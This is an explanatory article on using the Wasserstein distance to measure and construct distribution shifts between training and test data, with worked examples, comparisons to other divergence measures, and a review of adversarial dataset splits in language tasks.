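# Using the Wasserstein distance to measure and set how far test data lie from training data

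## What is the Wasserstein distance between training data and test data?

A machine-learning model learns from one collection of examples, the training data, and its developers then measure its accuracy on another, the test data. The Wasserstein distance, which computer scientists often call the earth mover's distance, measures how far apart the two collections are. Each collection can be thought of as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible examples. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. Identical collections are at distance 0. If the test data are the training data with every example shifted 3 units in the same direction, the distance is 3.

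The training examples come from a probability distribution called the training distribution, and the test examples come from the test distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data a model is later tested or used on.

In the most common test design, a random split, developers shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest, so the training and test data come from the same distribution. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates and poorly represent the data a model receives in use.

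Scores from a random split can be very optimistic, though the degree varies by case. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise which stretch of a historic German silver mine a walker was in from smartphone recordings of distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They trained 112 configurations under three ways of splitting the data. Median precision, averaged equally over 95 location classes, was 0.992 on a random split. It fell to 0.797 when the test recordings came from a phone absent from training, and to 0.532 when both the person and the phone were absent from training.

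Shift explains only part of that drop. The networks take overlapping windows of one long recording as input, and at the densest setting two consecutive windows share 99.86% of their samples. A random split therefore puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set, so part of the 0.992 comes from memorization. The random split was also little use for choosing a model. Platte and colleagues set aside 16 configurations that failed under all three splits, and among the rest, rank on the random split had almost no correlation with rank on a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11).

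Labels such as "new phone" and "new person" identify what changed between the training and test data, but not how large the shift is. An evaluator who can measure the shift can build a test set at a chosen distance from the training data and specify how large a shift a model must withstand.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution of labelled examples has two parts. The first, P(x), is how often each input x occurs. The second, P(y | x), is how often y is the correct label for a given x.

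In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but a cyclist still has the label "cyclist".

A change in P(y | x), which many authors call concept shift, alters the right answer for an unchanged input. For example, loan applicants with the same income and age may default more often after a recession than before it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) associates covariate shift mainly with images, which people label consistently, and changes in P(y | x) with tabular data, which often omit variables that affect the outcome.

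Subpopulation shift is a change in proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, write the training distribution as a mixture of domains d, such as hospitals or regions, with a weight q for each:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, and only their proportions differ. One classifier in the benchmark identifies land use from satellite images, and its accuracy was 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of regions, even when no region is new. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from a shift to unseen domains, such as when a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and then applied to slides from another.

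The categories overlap. A new mix of domains normally changes P(x), and it also changes P(y | x) if the same input gets different labels in different domains. For example, some reviewers might give three stars with the same words that others use for five.

### From distances between examples to a distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance is built from a ground metric d(x, z), which is the distance between a training example x and a test example z. For numbers, it can be the absolute difference. For images, it can be the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, or between the vectors that a trained network computes from them. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, describe optimal transport as a way to turn a distance between points into a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance therefore has the same units as the ground metric,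 and replacing an example with one that the ground metric places close to it changes the distance little, whether or not a model treats the two alike.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. A transport plan, or coupling, π gives the amount of probability mass that moves from each point x to each point z. These amounts are never negative. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at z must add up to Q(z).

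Suppose that 90% of the training data are at 0 and 10% are at 10, while the test data are split equally between the two points. This is a simple example of subpopulation shift. The optimal transport plan leaves 0.5 of the mass at 0 and 0.1 at 10, and moves the remaining 0.4 from 0 to 10. This requires splitting the mass at 0 between two destinations, which a transport plan allows.

Many plans satisfy the constraints, and the Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the best one:

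$$W_p(P,Q) = \left( \min_{\pi} \sum_{x,z} \pi(x,z)\, d(x,z)^p \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. With p = 1 the cost is the mean distance moved, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square. As p grows, the longest move increasingly dominates, and in the limit only that move counts:

$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \max_{(x,z)\,:\,\pi(x,z)>0} d(x,z)$$

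W-infinity is thus the smallest number r for which some plan turns P into Q without moving any mass further than r. (For continuous distributions, moves that carry zero mass in total do not count.)

Each of these is a distance in the strict mathematical sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of the two distributions' distances to any third distribution.

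In 1781, Gaspard Monge asked how to move soil from excavations to embankments with the least effort, sending all the soil from any one spot to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich, who was interested in production planning, allowed the soil to be split, which makes the problem a linear program. He helped found linear programming, which led to his share of a Nobel prize in 1975. Leonid Vaserstein used the distance in a 1969 paper on Markov processes. Roland Dobrushin found it there and named it after Vaserstein a year later, and English-language authors adopted the German spelling, "Wasserstein". Jorge Stolfi proposed the name "earth mover's distance" in 1994, and Yossi Rubner, Carlo Tomasi and Leonidas Guibas published it in 1998 in work on searching image databases. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) lists several other names, including "Mallows'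 distance", which some statisticians use.

### An example by hand

In a small example, the training points are at 0, 1 and 2 and the test points are at 1, 2 and 6, each with a third of its dataset's mass. When both datasets have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one best plan pairs them one to one (the reason is under "Computation by matching" below). Three points on each side allow only six such pairings, so they all fit in a table.

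| 0 goes to | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | Distances moved | Mean | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 2.45 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 2, 0, 4 | 2 | 2.58 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1, 5, 0 | 2 | 2.94 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 3.46 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 2.67 | 3.16 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 6, 1, 1 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 6 |

The smallest entry in each of the last three columns is the Wasserstein distance of that column's order, so W1 = 2, W2 = √6 ≈ 2.45, and W-infinity = 4. These distances always satisfy W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W-infinity, because a mean never exceeds a root mean square, which never exceeds a maximum.

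Four of the six pairings tie for the minimum under W1. Moving one point from 0 to 6 gives the same total distance as moving all three points right by 1, 1 and 4, and W1 depends only on that total, not on how the plan divides it into long and short moves. W2 separates these pairings because squaring makes one move of 4 count as much as sixteen moves of 1, so the optimal plan avoids long moves where it can. W-infinity depends only on the longest move.

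W1, W2 and W-infinity differ more when a small part of the data moves far. In the two-group example, with 40% of the mass moving from 0 to 10, W1 is 4, W2 is about 6.3 and W-infinity is 10. If only one example in a million changed group, W1 would fall to 0.00001 and W2 to 0.01, while W-infinity would still be 10. An evaluator who wants to allow a rare but drastic change should therefore set a limit on W1. A limit on W-infinity suits a test in which every example may change a little but none may change a lot. W-infinity is also harder to work with because, as Peyré and Cuturi point out, minimising it is not a convex problem, unlike the linear program behind W1 and W2.

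### Exact formulas in two cases

Most pairs of distributions have no formula for the distance between them, so a computer has to search for the best plan. Panaretos and Zemel highlight two exceptions.

One is data on a line. Let F(t) be the share of the training distribution at or below t, and G(t) the same share of the test distribution. These are the cumulative distribution functions, and W1 is the area between their graphs:

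$$W_1(P,Q) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(t) - G(t)|\, dt$$

This is because the gap between F and G at a position t is the least mass that any plan must move across t. If F(t) is 0.7 and G(t) is 0.4, for example, at least 0.3 of the mass must cross t from left to right. Adding up these amounts over all positions gives the smallest possible total of mass times distance. In the example of three points, F exceeds G by one third everywhere from 0 to 6, so the area is 6 × 1/3 = 2, which matches the table.

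For any order p, the best plan on a line keeps the points in order, so the lowest training value goes to the lowest test value, the median to the median, and the highest to the highest. If two routes cross, swapping their destinations never increases the average p-th power of the distance moved, so all crossings can be removed. W_p is the p-th root of the average of |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p over u from 0 to 1, where F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the training data lies, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for the test data.

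The other exception is W2 between two Gaussian distributions. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

$$W_2^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

In one dimension, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, the squared distance between a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 is (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 10, so W2 is about 3.16. The best plan moves each value x to 3 + 2x. The difference in means contributes 9 to the squared distance, and the difference in standard deviations contributes 1. More generally, for any two distributions with finite variance, squared W2 is the squared distance between their means plus the squared W2 between them after both are centred at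 zero.

The other orders give quite different distances for the same pair. W1 is only just above 3, because the stretching makes some values move further and others less far, and these changes nearly cancel in the mean. W-infinity is infinite, because a value x moves by 3 + x and a Gaussian has no largest x.

### The dual form of W1

W1 has a second definition, which involves no transport. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most the function's value can change per unit of distance moved in its input. Among all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1, find the one whose average differs most between the test distribution and the training distribution. That largest difference is W1:

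$$W_1(P,Q) = \max_{\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q} f(z) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P} f(x) \Big)$$

Half of the reason is that no such f can give more than W1. When a transport plan moves a grain of mass from x to z, the value of f at the grain's location changes by at most d(x, z). The mean of f over all the grains therefore changes by at most the mean distance moved. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest mean distance, and that distance is W1.

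It is less obvious that some f gives as much as W1, and Peyré and Cuturi explain why with a story about prices. A company has to ship goods from warehouses to factories, and a haulier charges a fee for each route. A vendor offers to take over the whole job for a collection price at each warehouse and a delivery price at each factory. The company checks only that, on every route, the collection and delivery prices add up to no more than the haulier's fee. Under that rule, the vendor's total bill cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest shipping plan. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that the highest total bill the rule permits equals that cost.

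When the haulier's fees are distances, the vendor needs only one price list. Let f(x) be the price of the goods at location x. The vendor buys at x for f(x), sells at z for f(z) and keeps the difference. The company checks that this difference is no more than the haulier's fee, so f(z) − f(x) ≤ d(x, z) for every x and z, which means f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. When the prices maximize the vendor's profit, the price rises by exactly the distance travelled on every route that the cheapest plan uses.

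For the three training points and three test points, f(x) = x is a best choice. The means are 1 and 3, so the difference is 2. But the difference in means can be smaller than W1. If two training points are at 0 and two test points are at −1 and 1, the means are equal, yet every training point has to move by 1, so W1 = 1. The function f(x) = |x| gives this distance, since its average is 0 on the training points and 1 on the test points.

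In model testing, the natural choice of f is the model's loss, its penalty for error on each example. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, its average on the test distribution exceeds its average on the training distribution by at most L × W1. Guarantees about performance under distribution shift start from this inequality.

### Inputs, labels or both

Everything so far applies to any two distributions, so an evaluator has to decide what the points are. If they are inputs alone, the distance does not depend on P(y | x), so a test set with the same images as the training set but all the labels reversed would be at distance 0. One remedy is to treat each input and its label as a single point, with a ground metric that adds a fixed amount when the labels differ. The evaluator then has to judge how much input distance a difference in label should equal.

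Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure the two parts separately, after showing that the usual definition of a concept shift can fail. That definition compares the training and test labels at each input x and averages the difference over the inputs. Suppose all the training images show daytime and all the test images show night. The training distribution gives the night images probability zero, so its P(y | x) can take any value on them without contradicting the distribution. The average difference is then arbitrary, and no amount of data can determine it.

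Their solution starts by finding the best transport plan between training inputs and test inputs, with a small added penalty that favours spread-out plans and makes the best one unique. For each pair of inputs that the plan connects, they compute W1 between the label distribution at the training input and the one at the test input. The average over all pairs is their measure of concept shift. When the two input distributions are identical and the penalty is zero, each input pairs with itself and the measure equals the usual one.

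Chen and Xia's measure can be positive even when the rule that connects inputs to labels has not changed. Suppose the correct label equals the input, y = x, in both distributions, and the test inputs are the training inputs plus 3. The labels that the transport plan pairs then differ by 3 on average, and the measure is 3 when the penalty is zero. When training and test inputs do not overlap, the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift therefore depends partly on how the inputs are paired. Telling the two apart requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that a cyclist is still a cyclist at night.

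### Computation by matching

Evaluators usually have two finite samples, not the distributions behind them. If both samples contain n equally weighted points, each training point can be paired with one test point so that the total distance between paired points, or the total squared distance for W2, is as small as possible. Splitting a point's mass among several others cannot lower this total. The permitted plans form a polytope whose corners are exactly the one-to-one pairings (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem), and the total is linear in the plan, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. W1 is the mean distance within the best pairing, and W2 is the square root of the mean squared distance within its best pairing.

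Checking every pairing, as in the table above, is impractical beyond small samples. Peyré and Cuturi note that 70 points already allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ pairings. Exact algorithms avoid checking them all. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) names the Hungarian and auction algorithms as the classical methods for matching. For the general problem, in which the samples may differ in size and mass may split, it describes the network simplex method or shortest-path methods such as that of Jonker and Volgenant as often preferable. According to Panaretos and Zemel, the running time of the best exact methods grows in the worst case as n³ log n.

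Exact matching is still practical at those rates for samples of ordinary size. In *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, Kamenetsky (2026) directed an AI agent that timed a standard exact solver on points in the plane, using a machine with two processor cores and 2 GB of memory. Matching 500 points to 500 took 0.01 seconds, and 8,000 to 8,000 took 11.5 seconds. Memory ran out near 12,000 because the solver stores the distance between every training point and every test point. On a line, where sorting both samples gives the best pairing, a million points took 0.11 seconds. The number of dimensions hardly affects the matching step, which uses only the table of distances.

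For a training set of a million images, the same machine would need most of a year if the time grew with the cube of n, and the table would have 10¹² entries. One way round this is to approximate the optimal plan by adding an entropy penalty, which forces the plan to spread its mass. Simple repeated rescaling can then solve the problem, and Panaretos and Zemel put the computation at the order of n². The resulting plan moves the mass at least as far in total as the true optimum, and usually farther. In Kamenetsky's tests with 500 points, a penalty weight equal to 1% of the average distance gave a plan that moved the mass 5.4% too far. Smaller penalties reduce the error but need many more steps. At these sample sizes the exact solver was faster and more accurate, though the approximate methods ran on the agent's own untuned code.

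The other way is to draw a few thousand points from each side and solve the matching between them exactly. This gives an empirical distance, which is above zero even when both samples come from the same distribution. In high dimensions that excess can be large.

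## Why use this distance rather than another measure of shift?

Statisticians have many ways to measure how much two distributions differ, and the choice of measure can determine whether the distributions count as close or far apart. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten measures, including W1, and gives examples in which one distribution approaches another under one measure but stays at the maximum distance from it under a different one.

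The table defines six common alternatives to W1. Its last column gives each measure's value when all the training data are at one point and all the test data are at another, a distance t away.

| Measure | Definition | Value for two points t apart |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | The mean of log(Q(z)/P(z)) over test examples z | Infinite |
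| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The average of two KL divergences, from P and from Q to an equal mixture of both | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | For data on a line, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions F and G | 1 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | The largest difference in mean between P and Q over a set of functions defined by a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two examples are | √(2 − 2e^(−t²/σ)) for the kernel e^(−d²/σ) |
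| Classifier accuracy | How often a classifier trained to tell training examples from test examples is right on held-out ones | Up to 100% |
| W1 | The smallest mean distance that turns P into Q | t |

Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon are f-divergences, which compare the probabilities that P and Q give to each point and ignore how far apart the points lie. For any distance t > 0, the KL divergence is infinite because the test point has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 because the equal mixture of P and Q gives each point probability ½.

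### Measures that reach a ceiling

The dual form of W1 shows why it behaves differently. W1 is the largest difference in means over functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which can rise by at most t between two points t apart. Total variation is also a largest difference in means, but over all functions with values between 0 and 1, so a function can be 0 at the training point and 1 at the test point even if the two points are very close. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) calls measures of this form "integral probability metrics", and they also include MMD. The kernel in the table limits both the steepness and the size of the functions, so MMD grows with t at first and levels off once t² is several times σ.

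Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 when two samples share no inputs, which is common in practice. Two photographs almost never agree in every pixel, so total variation computed directly on two samples of photographs is 1, whether the test photographs come from a random split or from another continent. An evaluator who wants mild, moderate and severe test sets would get the same number for all three.

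These measures also work badly as limits on a shift. Under a total variation limit of 0.5, half of the data may change in any way, while the other half must stay unchanged. Any finite limit on the KL divergence from a fixed training set allows only the proportions of the training examples to change, because a single new image makes the divergence infinite.

More data may not solve the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied networks trained to generate images that a classifier mistakes for real ones, while the classifier is trained to tell the two apart. They assume that each distribution lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as real images probably do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close the surfaces are,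 unless they line up in a way that a tiny random shift would undo. Under the same conditions, a classifier can separate the two distributions perfectly. When they froze a generator that already produced very good images and trained a new classifier against it, the classifier's error quickly fell towards zero.

Their concern was training generators, which cannot improve by following a measure that stays constant. The follow-up paper, *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), proposed W1 instead. It gives the example of two parallel line segments, for which W1 equals the gap between them, while the f-divergences stay at their maximum values for any nonzero gap.

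The case for the Wasserstein distance is weaker when both distributions have densities that overlap everywhere, because the KL divergence then also measures how far apart they are. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means Δ apart, the KL divergence is Δ²/2, which grows without limit. Total variation for the same pair is 0.68 at Δ = 2, 0.95 at Δ = 4 and 0.997 at Δ = 6, so further separation barely changes it.

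Real classifiers are also less accurate than the perfect one. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) trained a simple linear classifier on frequent words to tell sections of news text apart. Its accuracy was 64% on two sections of the same corpus and 69% when text from another news source replaced one of them. A weak classifier can therefore give a graded measure of shift, though the result depends on the classifier.

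A ceiling on the measure doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know whether the data have shifted. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several detectors on images with simulated shifts, though none of them used the Wasserstein distance. With 100 test images, the best method detected 47% of the shifts by applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class probability from an ordinary image classifier. The best version of MMD detected 43%, and a classifier trained to separate the two datasets detected 21%.

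### It is a true metric

*A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) prefers the Wasserstein distance partly because it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. These properties help in designing tests. For example, if one test set is at distance 5 from the training data and a second is at distance 1 from the first, the second must be between 4 and 6 from the training data.

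But requiring a metric rules out few of the alternatives. Total variation and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are metrics too, as are MMD with a suitable kernel (*Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, 2026) and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, 2018). Caron and colleagues mistakenly call the Jensen–Shannon divergence asymmetric, but it is symmetric, unlike the KL divergence.

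The Wasserstein distance had only a small practical advantage over KL divergence in the paper's own experiment. The task was to pick out pictures of clothing from a mixture with handwritten digits, using a classifier trained on the digits. The Wasserstein detector scored 85.3% and the KL detector 84.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Both detectors compared the classifier's output for a single image with a uniform distribution, so the result has little bearing on distances between whole datasets.

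### It has the units of the data

W1 is in the same units as the data, so an engineer can judge whether a W1 of 3 degrees between two sets of temperature readings is large. MMD can't be interpreted this way. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) criticises kernel tests, such as MMD, for returning values in units that are hard to interpret. It recommends classifier accuracy, which is easy to understand as the share of examples that the classifier assigns to the correct dataset.

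The Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the data, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) uses W1 to measure shifts in sensor readings of speed or flow, and has to divide each value by the largest one in its dataset before making such comparisons. It also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which doesn't need this step because rescaling the readings leaves it unchanged as long as their order is preserved. Which measure best predicts lost accuracy is a separate, empirical question. For pixels or the outputs of a neural network, a distance of 3 means little until the evaluator has another distance to compare it with.

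### It needs no density estimate

Calculating an f-divergence requires the probability or density at each point, which a sample of continuous data does not provide. Evaluators therefore often sort the values into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), a comparison of heart ultrasound datasets, uses histograms for the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences but calculates W1 directly from the feature values.

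The Wasserstein distance needs no density estimate, which is an advantage over f-divergences, but MMD, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and classifiers don't need one either. The W1 figure in the ultrasound study is an average of one-dimensional distances, one for each feature. Such an average can miss a shift entirely. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the test points are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature has the same values in both datasets, so the average is 0. But every point must move by 1, so the true W1 is 1.

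### Is it "easy to compute and parameter-free"?

Søgaard and colleagues looked for ways to split text datasets so that the test data differ as much as possible from the training data. They chose the Wasserstein distance because, they write, it is "easy to compute and parameter-free". The alternatives they cite include MMD, which needs a kernel and usually a kernel width. Measuring shift with a trained classifier requires choosing an architecture and training settings.

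The Wasserstein distance requires a ground metric, and the choice of metric can change which of two test sets is farther from the training data. Suppose the people in test set A are 10 years older than those in the training data, and the people in test set B earn $1,000 more. If age is measured in years and income in dollars, B is 100 times as far away as A, but if income is measured in thousands of dollars, A is 10 times as far away as B.

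The choice of order p can also reverse which of two test sets is farther from the training data. Suppose all the training data are at 0. One test set has all its data at 3, and another has 90% at 0 and 10% at 20. The first is farther under W1 (3 versus 2), but the second is farther under W2 (about 6.3 versus 3).

Once the evaluator has fixed the ground metric and the order, the exact Wasserstein distance has nothing left to tune, so it is parameter-free in that narrow sense. But the whole method is not, because the splitting procedure of Søgaard and colleagues still needs a test-set size and a distance between examples.

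The energy distance is an alternative to the Wasserstein distance. It is twice the mean distance between a training example and a test example, minus the mean distance between two training examples, minus the mean distance between two test examples. It needs a ground metric but no kernel width, density estimate or matching. It also has no upper limit, since it equals 2t when the training data and test data are each a single point and the points are t apart. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists it among the tools for monitoring medical models.

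W1 has a simpler scale than the energy distance. When every point shifts by the same amount, W1 equals that amount, while the energy distance grows roughly with the square of a small shift. If the training data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.1 gives an energy distance of 0.019 and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.075. W1 also provides a transport plan and the Lipschitz bound on a model's loss.

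### The case against: changed proportions

Suppose a group's share rises from 10% of the training data to 30% of the test data, and nothing changes within the group or among the other examples. If the group does not overlap with the other examples, total variation is 0.2. W1 is 0.2 D, where D is the W1 distance between the group and the other examples, because 20% of the mass has to move from the other examples to the group. If D is small, W1 is small, even if the model treats the group very differently from the other examples. For example, X-rays with a faint shadow on the lung may be very close in pixel distance to X-rays without one.

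The effect on accuracy does not depend on D. The satellite-image classifier that Koh and colleagues tested was 22.5 percentage points less accurate on images of Africa than on images of the Americas. If 20% of the data moved from the Americas to Africa and that gap held, overall accuracy would fall by 4.5 points.

The bound from the dual form, L × W1, still holds in such a case but is no longer useful. A loss that differs by 0.225 between groups a distance D apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.225/D, which grows without limit as D shrinks. The bound therefore never falls below 4.5 points, but an evaluator who looks only at W1 would still conclude the shift was tiny.

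W1 can also exaggerate a shift. In an example from Gibbs and Su, one distribution has all its mass at 0, while the other has 1/n of its mass at n and the rest at 0. W1 is 1 for every n, although total variation is only 1/n. One reading in a million that is off by a million units therefore gives the same W1 as shifting every reading by one unit.

### When an f-divergence is the better choice

An f-divergence suits a shift in which known kinds of example occur in new proportions. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025) study models trained across many users' devices, and want to guarantee performance for a new population, such as users in New York when the model was tested on users in Hong Kong. They use f-divergences when the same types of user recur in a different mix, and the Wasserstein distance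 when entirely new types may appear.

When the data come in labelled groups, an f-divergence can be computed from the count of each group, and it does not get stuck at its maximum because the same groups appear in both the training and test data. Total variation, which is an f-divergence, then also bounds the change in accuracy without a Lipschitz constant. If accuracy within each group stays the same, a total variation of 0.2 between the group shares means that overall accuracy can change by at most 20 percentage points.

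The KL divergence also reflects how rare a group was in the training data. It is 0.15 when a group rises from 10% to 30%, and 0.89 when a group rises from 0.1% to 20.1%. Total variation is 0.2 and W1 is 0.2 D for both shifts. The second shift is probably more dangerous, since only one in every thousand training examples came from that group.

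## How can a dataset be split so that the test part lies far from the training part?

An evaluator with only one dataset can still create a distribution shift by choosing which examples to hold out. In an adversarial split, the evaluator picks test examples that lie as far as possible from the rest.

The idea came out of a dispute about how to test language software. Many language datasets come with a "standard split" into training and test parts. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick re-ran nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Some published rankings did not hold when the data were split at random, so they argued for random splits. Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits also give overly optimistic results. They recommended collecting several independent test sets or, where that is not feasible, splitting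 the data adversarially.

### Why the worst split is out of reach

There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 test examples from 1,000, too many to compute the Wasserstein distance for each. Søgaard and colleagues note that finding the worst split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of examples. They relate the task to the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

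They therefore use an approximation:

1. Store all the examples in a ball tree, a data structure that groups nearby points into nested balls, so that a search for neighbours can skip most of the data.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre.
3. Find its k nearest neighbours and use them as the test set.
4. Train the model on the remaining examples and score it on the test set.
5. Repeat from a new random centre, and average the scores over five runs.

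### What is the distance between two examples?

The ball tree holds "the Wasserstein distances between the data points", but the paper does not define the Wasserstein distance between two single examples. Its pseudocode only names a "WassersteinBallTree".

On one reading, each example is a single point, so the Wasserstein distance between two examples is just their distance under the ground metric, and the procedure is an ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

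Another reading treats the features of one example as a list of numbers and computes W1 between two such lists. The W1 function in SciPy, a Python numerical library, would do this if given two feature vectors. The result would not depend on which feature each number belongs to. Suppose each sentence becomes a vector with a 1 for every vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for the rest. "Dogs bark" and "Prices fell" both have two ones, so their distance would be 0. In general, the distance between two sentences would be the difference in their number of distinct words, divided by the size of the vocabulary. The neighbours of a sentence would then be sentences of similar length on any subject, and the adversarial split would be close to a split by length.

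The two readings produce very different test sets, so anyone who reuses the method should state the features and the ground metric.

### How close does the procedure come to the maximum?

The procedure produces a compact test set, which usually lies farther from the training set than a randomly chosen one does. How much farther depends on where the random centre falls. The procedure never computes the distance between the two sets, so it cannot maximise that distance directly.

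Suppose 100 examples lie on a line, with 5 at −1, 90 at 0 and 5 at 1, and the test set must contain 10 of them. The farthest test set is the ten outer examples, which have a W1 of 1 from the rest. A nearest-neighbour search cannot find this set because the two outer groups are not next to each other. If the search starts from a centre at −1 or 1, it takes the five examples there and five from the middle, which gives a W1 of 0.56. A randomly chosen centre has a 90% chance of being at 0, and the search then takes all ten examples from the middle, which gives a W1 of only 0.11.

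Trying many centres and keeping the split with the largest distance would be an easy improvement. Søgaard and colleagues instead averaged the scores from their five centres, so their "adversarial" results describe a typical compact region of the data rather than the worst one.

### Results on seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues compared the adversarial splits with random splits and with a simple rule that puts the longest 10% of sentences in the test set. They then checked all three against newly collected data from similar sources, on which a user would expect the model to work:

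- **Part-of-speech tagging.** The tagger learned from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the new sample came from the Xinhua news agency.
- **Two probing tasks.** A simple classifier had to recover facts about a sentence from its BERT embedding (BERT is a language model from 2018). One task concerned the words in the sentence, and the other asked whether two adjacent words had swapped places. The original sentences came from one collection of books and the new ones from another.
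- **Headline generation.** The new sample came from 2004, after the training period.
- **Translation quality estimation.** The model predicted how much effort a person would need to correct a machine translation. A second, unofficial test set served as the new sample.
- **Emoji prediction.** The new sample was the last day of tweets in the dataset.
- **News classification.** The model sorted headlines by genre, and the new sample was the last year of the collection.

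Most scores in the table are error reductions. A score of 0.8 means that the model made 80% fewer errors than a random guesser or, for headlines, than a program that copies the input sentence. For quality estimation, the score is instead the root mean square error, so a higher number is worse.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
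| Probing: words | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Quality estimation (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. Adversarial splits were harder than random ones on every task, but the new samples were even harder on four: tagging, swapped words, quality estimation and news.

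Averaged over the seven tasks, the squared difference from the new-sample score is 0.031 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length and 0.013 for adversarial splits. These averages mix two kinds of score, and the swapped-words task contributes more than half of each average. Without that task, the averages are about 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004, so adversarial splits still come closest overall. Their lead is less clear on individual tasks. They gave the best estimate on four tasks, splits by length on two, and the random split on emoji prediction, where the adversarial split was far too pessimistic.

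A random split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the tagger's last layer, which takes neighbouring labels into account, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

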